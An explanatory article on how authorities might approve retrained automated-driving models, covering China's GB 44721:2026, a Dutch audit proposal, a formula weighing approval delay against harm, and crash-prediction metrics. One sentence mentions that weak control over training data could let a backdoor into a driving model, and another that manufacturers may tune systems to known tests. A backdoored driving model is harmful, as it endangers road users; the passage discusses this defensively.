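China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed. The summary of the standard on GlobalAutoRegs is mostly about how a car must bring itself to a safe stop. It doesn't cover retraining or updates, so it doesn't show how China would treat a model that learns after approval.

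### Should every retrained model need a new approval?

In October 2026, the Netherlands gave the UN forum's AI experts a proposal for a different approach, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. An authority would audit how a manufacturer manages its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors its cars in use. This would add to the existing audits of safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal is meant to avoid both special test procedures for AI and the need to re-approve model updates.

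The best argument for allowing updates without waiting for each one to be approved is that the wait can itself cause harm. If a fault occurs four times a week across a fleet and approval of the fix takes eight weeks, the fault will occur about 32 more times in the meantime. The manufacturer can reduce that number by keeping its cars away from situations that trigger the fault, as Waymo did with flooded roads, but this isn't possible for every fault.

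Authorities may also struggle to judge a new model. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) points out that the private sector employs most of the people with the necessary skills. It also warns that manufacturers may tune their systems to known test scenarios, in which case passing a repeated government test would prove very little.

An audit can also find problems that a driving test can't. By asking who can alter the training data and whether anyone would notice, an auditor might find a weakness that could let in a backdoor.

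A careful process can still produce a bad version. Waymo's release process might have impressed an auditor, but it let the school bus fault through. A government driving test could easily have missed it too.

Renewed checks are especially important for end-to-end networks, because retraining one on construction zones can also change how it responds to pedestrians. An authority therefore has no obvious way to narrow what it rechecks. Japan has asked the UN forum to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. It is concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to establish why a vehicle using one crashed.

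To keep small updates from adding up unnoticed, an authority could compare each new version with the one it originally approved and require a new approval once the total difference became too large.

Supporters of lighter approval rely heavily on monitoring cars after release. The European Commission presented some evidence for this in October 2026. Its researchers used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, you could pick out the crash from following distance about 88 per cent of the time.

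An authority could therefore use these measurements to spot a version that has started driving too close to other cars, but only after that version is on the road. Neither measurement would reveal a car that passes a stopped school bus with nobody nearby.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how long it takes. Suppose an update fixes a fault that occurs four times a week, and the check takes *d* weeks. Let *p* be the chance that the check catches a new fault in the update, and *h* the number of incidents that this fault would otherwise have caused. If all the incidents are equally serious, the check prevents more harm than it causes when:

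*p* × *h* > 4*d*

If a check takes eight weeks and has a 5 per cent chance of catching a new fault, the fault would have to cause more than 640 incidents to justify the wait. If the check took one day, the threshold would be only about 11 incidents. For an update that only makes the ride more comfortable, waiting causes no extra incidents, so any check that might catch a fault reduces harm. It would therefore make sense to have a faster procedure for urgent safety fixes than for other updates.

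Authorities could check each new software version quickly by running it through their own collection of simulated scenarios. The International Transport Forum recommends continuously updating and randomising test scenarios, which would make it harder for manufacturers to prepare for them. Such checks would be expensive because authorities would need a realistic simulator, access to each manufacturer's software and people who understand both.

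Even a one-day check would be far too slow for a car that changes itself as it drives. Before the car goes on sale, an authority could approve only the limits on what it may learn, and the manufacturer would have to show that the car drives safely whatever it learns within those limits.
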